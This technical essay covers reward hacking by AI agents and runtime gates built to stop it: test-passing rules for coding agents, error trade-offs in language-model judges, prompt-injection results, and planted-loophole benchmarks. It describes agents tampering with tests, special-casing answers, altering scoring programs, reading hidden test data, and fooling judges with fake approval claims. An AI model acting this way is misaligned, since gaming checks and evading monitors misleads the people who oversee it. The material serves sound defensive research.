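An agent that fixes bugs may earn a reward when the program's tests pass. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the agent earns a single reward if the final code passes every test. The agent can't earn more by breaking a test and repairing it. But on hard problems almost every attempt earns nothing, so trainers look for ways to reward partial progress. If a trainer gave 1 point whenever a failing test began to pass, the agent could break the test, fix it and earn the point again, as the parcel robot does with a shelved parcel.

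Xu and colleagues instead score the state of the code at several points in an attempt. The steps leading up to each point get a credit equal to that score minus the average final score of the other attempts. Breaking a test lowers this credit but may leave it positive. If an attempt's score drops from 0.8 to 0.6 while the other attempts' final scores average 0.3, the steps that caused the drop still get a credit of 0.3, and training makes them more likely.

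Two rules would protect the finished work:

1. A test that has passed must still pass before any later change is accepted.
2. The agent may not alter the tests.

For each test t, the first rule is G(submit → (once passed_t → passes_t)), where "once" means "at some earlier step" and passes_t is the result of running the test on the submitted code. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a gate whose rules run in the proof language Lean, provides the operators "once", "previous" and "since". A designer can also use "since" to require a successful test run with no edits after it.

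The first rule applies only when the agent submits a change. Programmers often break things halfway through a repair, so a rule that covered every edit would block most legitimate work. But the agent can still break and fix a test repeatedly in its own copy, so the trainer has to give points only for accepted changes. A test that passes in one accepted version then passes in all later ones, so it can earn its point only once.

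### Following the calls through the gate

Suppose the agent has to fix a date parser. Tests T1 and T2 pass at the start, and T3 fails.

| Step | Call | Check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests: T1 and T2 pass | Exact: the gate records the results | Allow |
| 2 | Edit the parser | Exact: the file is outside the test folder | Allow |
| 3 | Run the tests: T1 and T3 pass, T2 fails | Exact: the gate adds T3 to its record | Allow |
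| 4 | Submit the change | Exact, rule 1: T2 passed before and now fails | Block |
| 5 | Change T2's expected answer in the test folder | Exact, rule 2: the file is protected | Block |
| 6 | Change a data file elsewhere that T2 reads | Judgement, rule 2: is this file part of the test? | Depends on the judge |
| 7 | Make the parser return the right answer for T2's exact input only | Neither rule covers this | Allow |
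| 8 | Replace that line with a real fix and submit: all pass | Exact, both rules | Allow |

Steps 6 and 7 are realistic. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways that coding agents tamper with the standard of correctness, including changing expected outputs, changing stored snapshots and adding markers that skip a test. The gate can catch a skipped test if and only if rule 1 requires the test to pass, not just to avoid failing. Special-casing, as in step 7, is harder to detect. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) detects it by giving agents five tests, one of which contradicts the written specification. A solution that passes the original version of that test must have been written to fit it. Ordinary tasks have no test that a correct solution is known to fail, so the designer needs hidden tests or a judge to detect special-casing.

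The exact checks also block legitimate work. Renaming a function requires changing every test that calls the old name, which rule 2 forbids. Removing a feature should make its tests stop passing, which rule 1 forbids. Rule 1 also blocks an agent that gives up on T3, restores the original code and submits a small improvement to something else, because T3 passed at step 3. Counting only passes in accepted versions would avoid this. Unreliable tests also cause false blocks. With 50 tests that each fail at random 1% of the time, the gate would reject about 39% of sound submissions.

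In one case in *The Verification Horizon*, an agent that was told not to modify tests decided to create a separate test file for the bug. A rule that protects the whole test folder would block this, even though the new file leaves the existing tests unchanged.

As with the parcels, a person can approve exceptions as long as the agent can't write the approval itself. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, takes its facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that the user has agreed, or that all tests pass, has no effect. In *NOMOS*, each approval covers one attempted call, so a retry after a failure needs a new one. For the coding agent, the gate should run the tests itself, because an agent that can run programs can also print a false test report.

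The coding example is hypothetical. Researchers have tested gates on tool calls in several recent projects, but none of the four described below rewarded an agent for undoing finished work and redoing it. The experiments measure how well gates enforce other rules, including some that depend on a run's history, and what drawbacks this enforcement has.

### What a gate can guarantee

Ray considers a gate that must decide before each irreversible call. It must stop every violation and leave every compliant run unchanged. Its memory is limited to a finite set of modes, a few stored values, and counters that it can keep separately for each recipient, file or other key. Ray proved that such a gate can enforce exactly the safety properties whose violations this memory can recognise.

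The gate can enforce a safety property by following the run with its automaton and refusing any call that would lead to a violation. Conversely, if a rule isn't a safety property, some endless run breaks it even though, after any finite number of calls, the run could still continue acceptably. Since the run so far might turn out to be compliant, the gate has to allow each next call, and it therefore allows the whole forbidden run.

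A gate that must decide on each tool call at once can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". It must allow a payment because a confirmation may follow, but it can't take the payment back if none ever comes. Substituting a different call doesn't solve this. An edit automaton could hold the payment back while it waits for the confirmation.

The rule "the agent eventually repairs every test it breaks" is unenforceable for the same reason. Rule 1 avoids this problem by applying the requirement when the agent submits its work, because the gate can block the submission.

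Software can enforce a limit on how much the agent may transfer to each recipient per day by keeping one counter for each recipient and day. A designer may also want software to check whether a set of rules could ever block anything, since a mistake might have made the rules useless. Ray proved that no algorithm can always decide this if the rules use two counters that can go down as well as up. An algorithm can decide it when counters only increase and each rule compares them with fixed numbers, as in a spending cap or a limit on rejected submissions per test.

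### The price of a fallible judge

The theorem assumes that the gate's labels are correct. If a language model has to judge whether a call is a violation, the gate will miss some violations and block some compliant calls. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

Ray simulates a judge that gives each call a score. Scores for compliant calls follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and scores for violations follow one with mean 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the cut-off gives these error rates:

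| Violations missed | Compliant calls blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other use of the same score can do better for a single decision, so improving the trade-off requires better information.

The risk of missing a violation also grows with the number an agent attempts in a run. If it attempts 20 and the judge independently misses each with a probability of 5%, at least one gets through 64% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require a miss rate of about 0.5%, at which the gate would block about 52% of compliant calls.

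The same tool call can be authorised or unauthorised depending on its context. Ray made 123 pairs in which the call was identical and only the source of the instruction differed, being either the user or untrusted text. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs, while a judge with 3 billion parameters gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs.

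In another test, 23 judges scored 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. When Ray chose cut-offs to limit missed malicious instructions to 5%, every judge blocked everything. This happened because each calibration used only half of the malicious examples, fewer than the 19 this method needs to certify a 5% limit without blocking everything. With a 10% limit, one of the better judges missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones.

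Adding a short claim of administrator approval to the malicious instructions raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A coding agent might similarly describe a weakened test as a correction, so the judge should see the change itself and not just the agent's explanation.

### How blocking changes the next proposal

Two agents could behave identically without a gate but respond differently when a gate blocks an edit to a test. One might fix the program, while the other might add code that handles only that test. Ray proved that records of ungated runs, even combined with the judge's exact error rates, aren't always enough to determine how much a gate will hurt the agent's performance, so the designer has to run the agent with the gate in place.

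Ray limited the risk of a violation to 5% in a small model where a blocked agent gets a second attempt. A gate with full memory of the run blocked an average of 0.55 compliant calls per run, compared with 1.14 for a gate with a fixed cut-off. The first attempt and the gate's response to it provided evidence about the second attempt.

Ray also tested gates on a live agent, the small model Qwen2.5-7B. It carried out banking, messaging, travel and office tasks from AgentDojo while hidden instructions in the material it read tried to redirect it. A second language model scored each proposed call. There were 949 runs in each condition:

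| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, high cut-off | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, lower cut-off | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter gate clearly prevented attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

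Ray then repeated 389 of the tasks and compared the runs in pairs. When the strict gate was compared with no gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking sometimes led the agent into a different attack. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate may be due to chance, because the ungated agent's results also varied, from 45 successful attacks on these tasks in the first experiment to 38 in the second. Attackers caused the violations, so the results are little evidence about an agent that has learned to look for gaps in a rule because doing so earns reward.

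### Telling the agent what to do next

A blocked agent often needs guidance on what to do instead. The *Follow the STARs* shield pushes an agent towards its goal, and *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to tool calls. A language model translates a written manual into temporal rules, and software compiles these into a graph of the agent's calls and their possible results. A solver checks the data in each call, and another language model turns free-text results into labels.

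In *MENTOR*'s travel example, the agent must check the distance before booking anything and may not book a flight for a trip under 500 kilometres. If the agent tries to book before checking, *MENTOR* blocks the call, returns the rule and suggests the distance check. It tracks each route separately, so checking one route doesn't permit a booking on another. It enforces the requirement to eventually book by blocking the "done" call until the agent has made the booking, though the run still ends if it reaches a limit on the number of calls.

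Anand and colleagues tested this on live agents and counted a task as a success only if all five attempts passed the benchmark's check of the agent's calls. On one set of airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose from 34% to 61%. The smallest gain for a proprietary model was on retail tasks, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 23% to 26%, well within the margin of error. With other guards that lacked such guidance, agents often repeated the same blocked call. The added delay was negligible, and the most expensive labelling model cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task.

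These results are good evidence that a gate can enforce history-dependent rules and help an agent finish its work. But the agents were breaking office procedures, not exploiting a reward. A coding gate could give similar advice at step 4 by reporting that T2 has stopped passing, although an agent trying to special-case T2 could also use that information.

### Checking a whole run with a solver

Some violations appear only when a program compares several tool calls. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds moving objects in dashcam video. The agent first estimates how the camera moved, and a rule requires it to validate that estimate before using it. In one recorded run, every individual call looked normal, but the agent validated only the final output.

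*VIGIL* records each call as an event with an action, named data, an output and a success or failure. Besides the absence, precedence and response patterns described earlier, its rules can limit how many events may pass before a response, judge only the final state, or forbid a step after some trigger until another event occurs. A variable can tie two events to the same value. For the coding agent, this gives a useful rule:

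before "submit version x", there must be a successful "run tests on version x".

A test result for an older version would not satisfy it.

To check a rule, *VIGIL* gives a solver the recorded facts and a formula stating what compliance requires. If the two contradict each other, the run has broken the rule, and the solver returns a smallest set of conflicting conditions, which identifies the call at fault. Checks for missing steps need a complete record, because the software assumes that any event not in the record never happened. Checks of prohibitions and preconditions can block a pending call, but a requirement for a later response can't be checked until the run ends.

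Li and colleagues tested the system on 152 recorded runs of agents using "skills", packages of instructions and tools for particular jobs. They had labelled 72 runs as violations and 80 as compliant. They compared the system with AgentSpec and Progent, which check one pending call at a time, and with a language model that read the whole run.

| System | Violations detected (of 72) | Compliant runs flagged (of 80) |
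|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The choice of runs probably favoured *VIGIL*, since the researchers kept a violation only if they could identify the responsible events in the record. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, the language-model judge did almost as well as *VIGIL*. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that testing rules that depend on history requires benchmarks that record it.

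Checking a run took 4.38 seconds on average. Translating the skill's instructions into rules with a language model took 4.05 seconds of that, and the solver took 0.27 seconds. A designer could store the translated rules and reuse them. The test used recorded runs, so it couldn't measure how blocking affects task completion.

The monitor missed one violation because it watched only tool calls. A script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, but the monitor recorded only the call that started the script. A coding agent could likewise use a script to rewrite tests, so the gate should also compare the test files with protected copies before it accepts a change. Some false alarms came from the translation of the rules. For example, a rule about bulk changes to a calendar lost the word "bulk" and flagged a single rescheduled event.

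Li and colleagues also applied the system to 216 runs of published skills, with harmless substitutes for external programs. It raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34. In one run, an agent overwrote an existing instructions file despite a rule forbidding it. This is the closest any of these tests comes to an agent undoing finished work, but no reward encouraged the agent to do this.

### Combining uncertain labels

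If a rule depends on several uncertain labels, the gate has to combine their probabilities. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that redacts file A, merges it with file B and emails the result. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

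If these events are independent, the probability that sensitive data from A survives is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The chance that either file leaks something is then 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. But the tool may fail only on the kind of data that A contains, which raises the risk from A to 10%. If those failures also never coincide with sensitive data in B, the total is 30%. A gate that blocks at 30% would wrongly allow the email if it calculated the risk as though the events were independent.

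The same mistake could affect the coding agent. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of weakened tests. A designer who assumes their errors are independent expects 1% of weakened tests to get past both judges, but if both miss the same tests, 10% will.

Calculating the worst case exactly requires considering every combination of labels, and the number of combinations doubles with each added label. Solko-Breslin and colleagues track only the probability of each label and each pair of labels. They proved that their estimate is never below the true worst case, though it may be higher.

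They tested the method on 197 recorded sequences of shell commands and 377 recorded agent runs. The risk figures were randomly generated, and the researchers added a final data-sharing step to each shell sequence. A gate was correct if it blocked exactly those runs whose worst-case risk exceeded a limit. With a limit of 20% on the shell sequences, these were the results:

| Method | Risky runs allowed | Unnecessary blocks, as a share of all blocks |
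|---|---|---|
| Worst-case estimate | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation assuming independence | 40% | 0% |
| Separate cut-off for each label | 28% | 1% |

The proof guarantees the zero in the first column, so the share of blocks that were unnecessary is more informative. It never exceeded 2% in either collection at any of the three risk limits. Assuming independence can also cause unnecessary blocks. In a simulation where all the input files tended to be sensitive together, 39% of the blocks at the 20% limit were unnecessary.

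The worst-case estimate took an average of 221 milliseconds on the shell sequences and 303 milliseconds on the agent runs, compared with about 1 second and 7 seconds for an earlier method, Praline. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call the share of justified blocks "utility", but they did not measure whether agents completed their tasks. The tests concerned leaks of sensitive data, and no agent was rewarded for causing a leak.

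The method becomes less useful over long runs. As an agent merges more uncertain material, the worst-case risk can approach 100% even if each source is probably harmless. The gate then has to block nearly everything or repeatedly ask a person for approval, and people who get too many requests may stop reading them carefully.

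## Testing whether the enforcement works

An enforcer can block every forbidden command and still leave the task unfinished or the loop open. The designer therefore has to test the robot and the enforcer together. Five measures separate most of the possible failures:

- Violations: how often a shelved parcel comes down, whatever the cause.
- Intervention rate: the share of steps at which the enforcer blocks or replaces the robot's action.
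- False blocks: the share of harmless actions that the enforcer blocks.
- Task completion: the share of runs that finish with both parcels on the shelf.
- Reward gap: the number of placements that earned a reward, minus the number of parcels on the shelf at the end.

These counts should come from a source that neither the reward nor the enforcer uses, such as a second camera or a person watching recordings. A test that uses the monitor's labels will repeat the monitor's mistakes.

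### Reading the results

The table shows six ways a run could go under the original reward. The rule is "never remove a shelved parcel", the shield replaces each forbidden removal with "wait", and a run stops after 20 steps.

| What the robot does | Parcels that come down | Intervention rate | Task completed | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places both parcels and finishes | 0 | 0% | Yes | 0 |
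| Places both, then waits | 0 | 0% | No | 0 |
| Places both, then keeps trying to remove one | 0 | 90% | No | 0 |
| Places A across the whole shelf, then keeps trying to move it | 0 | 95% | No | 0 |
| Places both, knocks one down and replaces it eight times, then finishes | 8 | 0% | Yes | 8 |
| Rests A on the shelf's lip, where the reward counts it and the monitor doesn't, and takes it off again, ten times | 0 | 0% | No | 10 |

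The third and fourth runs look almost the same in the results because many interventions with low completion can mean either that the robot is still pursuing the loop or that the rule blocks the task. To tell these apart, the designer can turn the enforcer on and run a fixed script of legitimate work that includes ordinary mistakes, such as a misplaced parcel. If the enforcer blocks the script, the rule needs an exception. If the script finishes, the robot's reward probably needs fixing.

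If the enforcer rarely intervenes and the robot rarely finishes the task, that suggests nothing is pushing the robot to finish. If the robot usually finishes but needs many interventions, that suggests it depends on the enforcer, as some of Könighofer and colleagues' Snake players did. A robot that usually finishes can still be stuck for a while in a loop of collecting rewards. The robot in the fifth run, for example, collects eight extra rewards before it finishes the task.

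*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes tests in a game where the player was not supposed to eat ghosts. A supervisor that enforced this rule reduced the average number eaten from 0.85 to zero, but the agent's win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6%. Agents that had the supervisor and also learned the rules themselves got the best results.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports a much better result. It scores task success and exploitation separately, since an agent can get the right answer by cheating. Thaman ran 13 language models on multi-step data and programming tasks, then restricted their access to files and made the scoring stricter. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after).

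For tasks without parcels to count, measuring the reward gap requires a hidden measure of the real work. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a public test score to improve and kept a second test hidden. On prediction tasks, the median difference between an agent's errors on the two tests was 1.005 in runs that judges classed as reward hacking and 0.012 in the others. The judges saw the hidden scores, so this contrast partly reflects how they classified the runs. But 72% of the runs not classed as reward hacking also did slightly worse on the hidden test. The designer should therefore compare the gap with the gap in honest runs, which may not be zero.

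False blocks are the hardest to count because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. In a simulator, the designer can copy the state before each block and let the action go ahead in the copy. If the outcome depends partly on chance, the designer needs more than one copy, because a parcel placed at an unbracketed edge may stay up for several steps even though the shield was right to block the placement.

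### An acceptance test in stages

The designer should set the pass marks before seeing any results, and then:

1. Run a script that tries every known way of breaking the rule, and count the misses for each way separately.
2. Run scripts of honest work, including mistakes and their repair, and count the false blocks.
3. Run the trained robot on the same tasks with and without the enforcer, and compare all five measures. (The runs without it belong in a simulator.)
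4. Train the robot further with the enforcer on, and repeat the measurements.
5. Repeat the whole test after any change to the reward, the rule, the model or the robot.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) used a similar combination of scripted attacks, harmless control runs and ordinary agents. The agents built machine-learning models and could inflate their scores by altering the scoring program or by reading the test data during training. Protecting the scoring program stopped agents from altering it, but the scripted attacker still read the test data in all 120 runs. Blocking access to the test data stopped this but not tampering with the scoring program. Using both defences together stopped both attacks.

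The ordinary agents tampered with the scoring in about half of their runs when they could, and never tried to read the test data. With the scoring program protected, a test that used only those agents would have found no cheating, and would have missed that the test data could still be read. The harmless controls raised no false alarms, but they made no edits, so they couldn't be used to check whether the defences interfere with normal work.

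Zero failures in 120 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%, as Atinafu and Cohen's confidence interval shows. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, recommends reporting the number of independent runs, how the testers decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after they closed the loophole.

### How many misses the parcel reward can tolerate

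Suppose each attempted removal slips past the detector with an independent probability p, and a blocked attempt costs the robot one step. Let V be the value of attempting removals forever once both parcels are on the shelf. If an attempt succeeds, the robot earns 1 by replacing the parcel and is then back where it began. If the attempt fails, the shelf is still full. So

V = γ[p(1 + γV) + (1 − p)V],

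which gives

V = γp / ((1 − γ)(1 + γp)).

Finishing is worth 5 points, so the robot does better by finishing when V is below 5. The second column of the table shows the highest miss rate for which this holds. The third shows the same limit when the robot also loses 0.1 points for each blocked attempt. The last column shows how many scripted removals the detector must catch without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below the limit in the second column.

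| Discount factor γ | Highest tolerable miss rate | With a penalty of 0.1 per block | Removals to catch in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 35% | 43% | 7 |
| 0.99 | 5.3% | 14% | 55 |
| 0.999 | 0.5% | 9.6% | 595 |

A detector that misses 5% of removals is just good enough at a discount factor of 0.99, where attempting forever is worth 4.72. At 0.999, with the same detector, attempting forever is worth 47.6. A robot with a discount factor this high loses little by failing an average of 19 times before it succeeds, so a small penalty for each failure is most useful for such a robot.

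These limits only determine which behaviour earns the most reward. A robot that is still exploring will cause some parcels to fall if the miss rate is above zero. If a single fall does serious harm, the designer needs a much stricter limit.

The calculation also depends on the misses being independent. Suppose the detector always detects removals with the gripper but misses every parcel pushed off from behind, and 1% of the scripted removals are pushes. The measured miss rate is then 1%, well within the limit at 0.99. But the robot can learn to push every time, which makes p equal to 1 and the loop worth 49.75, the same as with no detector. The designer should therefore judge a detector by its highest miss rate for any one method of removal.

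Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, observed this difference when they trained language models on arithmetic and deliberately added errors to the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final performance. When the checker instead passed every answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number as the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that their final success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for models trained with an accurate checker. It also reports that the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

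A checker with a lower error rate can even produce less accurate models. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one. When the researchers narrowed the checker to accept errors on one side only, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because training pushed them in one consistent direction. These experiments concern programs that hand out rewards, not enforcers, but a missed removal has the same effect for the parcel robot because it leads to another +1.

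A miss rate can also change as the agent learns. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They recommend measuring the checker's errors on the agent's own behaviour at the start and end of training.

### When a repair moves the exploit

After the designer blocks one exploit, the robot may turn to another. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this with a small language model that learned to solve maths problems while other language models judged its answers. Some judges accepted empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:".

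Lyu and colleagues calculated the "exposure" of each kind of empty answer by multiplying how often the model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it first exploited the answer with the highest exposure. The answer that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs.

They then repeated four runs with one kind of answer blocked. In two, they blocked the answer that the judge accepted most readily, and nothing changed because the model was exploiting a different one. In the other two, they blocked the exploit that the model had used before. This delayed the start of exploitation by only 10 training steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300, and the model used another empty answer instead.

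The model rarely produced such answers by itself, so Lyu and colleagues first trained it on examples of them. Without that training, it exploited nothing in 300 steps. The experiment is good evidence about which available exploit comes first, but weaker evidence about how often exploits arise naturally.

Suppose the parcel robot bumps the shelf hard enough to drop a parcel on 2% of its steps, and the detector misses half of these falls. The robot also pushes a parcel off from behind on 0.1% of its steps, and the detector misses all of these falls. Per 1,000 steps, bumping then causes 10 undetected falls and pushing causes 1. The robot will probably learn the bumping exploit first, even though the detector misses a larger share of the falls from pushing. If the designer fixes only the bumping exploit, pushing becomes the most promising one, whereas one-time bonuses would remove the benefit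 of both.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), agents search for ways to earn an undeserved reward, and the exploits they find guide the next repair. After a repair, the method checks that honest work can still succeed and tests the result against stronger agents that took no part in the search. Thaman's results are a reason to make the tasks harder as well. Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks but used them in 1.2% of runs on harder versions. That increase is too small to be reliable by itself, but none of the 13 models had a lower exploit rate on the harder tasks.

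### Four more failures and how to test for them

**An action the rule doesn't cover can have the same effect as a forbidden one.** If the robot already takes such an action, the monitor that checks whether shelved parcels stay shelved will report it. To find such actions earlier, the designer can train a second robot in simulation, with the enforcer on, and reward it only when a shelved parcel comes down. Any success reveals a gap in the enforced rule, but failure is weaker evidence that there is none, because a longer search might have found one.

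**The robot stops just short of what the monitor counts as done.** In the last run of the first table, the robot rests parcel A on the lip of the shelf. The reward's sensor counts the parcel as shelved, but the monitor's label requires it to be fully inside, so the rule never applies. The designer can test for this by moving a parcel across the edge a centimetre at a time and recording when each signal changes. During runs, every rewarded placement should coincide with a change in the monitor's label. The designer can remove the mismatch by computing the reward from the monitor's label.

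**The environment model is wrong.** A test can compare each observed step with the outcomes the model allows and raise an alarm at the first step that isn't among them. Shields that allow for uncertain probabilities still need this check, because they too assume a list of possible outcomes. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that monitors whether the environment still behaves as the safety proof assumes and, if it doesn't, guides the agent back towards situations the model covers. The designer should also make a bracketed parcel fall in simulation to test the fallback.

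A shield that learns its model from experience does not prevent all unwanted behaviour. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), such a shield reduced the average number of training episodes with unwanted behaviour from 1,884 to 177 in a water-tank task, but only from 6,403 to 5,662 in a self-driving task.

**Two rules together allow no action.** Suppose a second rule requires the robot to lighten the shelf immediately when a weight alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds while two parcels are on the shelf, the robot must remove a parcel that the first rule forbids it to remove. If the designer has a model, software can list every reachable state in which the combined rules allow no action. The enforcer should also log these conflicts separately from ordinary blocks. The usual remedy is to relax one of the rules, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*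 suggests for cases where no safe action exists.

However, an exception for the alarm, like the one for misplaced parcels, gives a robot rewarded for every placement a reason to trigger the exception. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* counts deliberately triggering an exception as norm avoidance, and mentions an earlier agent that broke its norms in deadlocks it could have avoided. Comparing how often the trained robot and the honest script run into a conflict tests for this behavior.

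### Planting a loophole on purpose

Testers usually have to decide after a run whether an agent cheated. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting the loopholes themselves, so that software can record each use. They started with 21 text games, such as Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, and gave the agent a simulated file system alongside each game. It contained up to two of four kinds of loophole. For example, a bug in Wordle completes a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word, and one in Tower of Hanoi lets the agent put a large disc on a smaller one.

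The test covered 12 language models, which have since been superseded, playing games in series of three. A series counted as hacked if the model used a planted loophole in any of the three games.

| Planted loophole | Average hack rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| A file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| A file with the solution | 12.7% | 0% to 56% |
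| A file that lets the agent add to what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0% to 31% |

Averaged over the four kinds, the rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Small differences between models mean little. For example, GPT-5.4 exploited bugs in 28% of series and GPT-5.4 mini in 40%, but with 25 series each, that is a difference of three series.

In further experiments with five models, hacking generally became more common as the games became harder. Forbidding it in the prompt reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. In series of ten Wordle games, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again, so a short test may end before the first hack and miss the repeated hacking that would follow.

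Some recorded hacks may be innocent. The software counts opening the solution file as a hack, even though the standard instructions didn't forbid looking at other files. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. Other cases were much less ambiguous, because the model's written reasoning described the bug and a plan to exploit it.

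A designer could plant a loophole in the parcel simulation by adding an undocumented "tilt" command that tips a parcel off the shelf and that the enforcer ignores. The software logs every use, so the designer can see whether the robot finds and exploits the command, and whether the five measures would have revealed the exploit to someone who didn't know about it. If the robot uses the command hundreds of times and the reward gap stays at zero, the acceptance test is faulty.

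### Loopholes that nobody planted

An acceptance test that catches nine of ten planted loopholes can be expected to catch 90% of real ones only if the real ones resemble the planted ones, and designers can plant only loopholes they have thought of. Even among planted loopholes, how often an agent exploits one kind is a poor predictor of how often it exploits another. GPT-5.4 mini never opened the solution file but exploited 40% of the bugs. In Prasad and colleagues' tests, the hacking rate was 82.5% on one type of task and 16.3% on another.

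A low rate may also mean that the agent failed to find the loophole. In one of Roth and colleagues' Wordle tests, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always opened the solution file when the instructions gave its location, but never when they had to look for it. A more capable successor might find the file without help.

Roth and colleagues' method also assumes that the original game has no bugs. If a model wins through a bug that nobody planted, the software records the win as honest. Thaman's detection rules have a similar limit. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had marked as clean and found no missed exploits, but warns that future models may use strategies that the rules don't cover.

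*BenchShield* (2026), a study of how agents cheat on benchmarks, found reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded runs. In one recurring exploit, which was missing from the study's list of categories, the scoring program loaded the agent's submitted file in a way that let the agent run its own code during the evaluation. The agents did legitimate work before they cheated, so inspecting only the environment at the start and the answer at the end would have missed the exploits.

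The reward gap can reveal loopholes that nobody anticipated, provided that the exploit can't also distort the independent count, so it is worth measuring for as long as the robot is in use.
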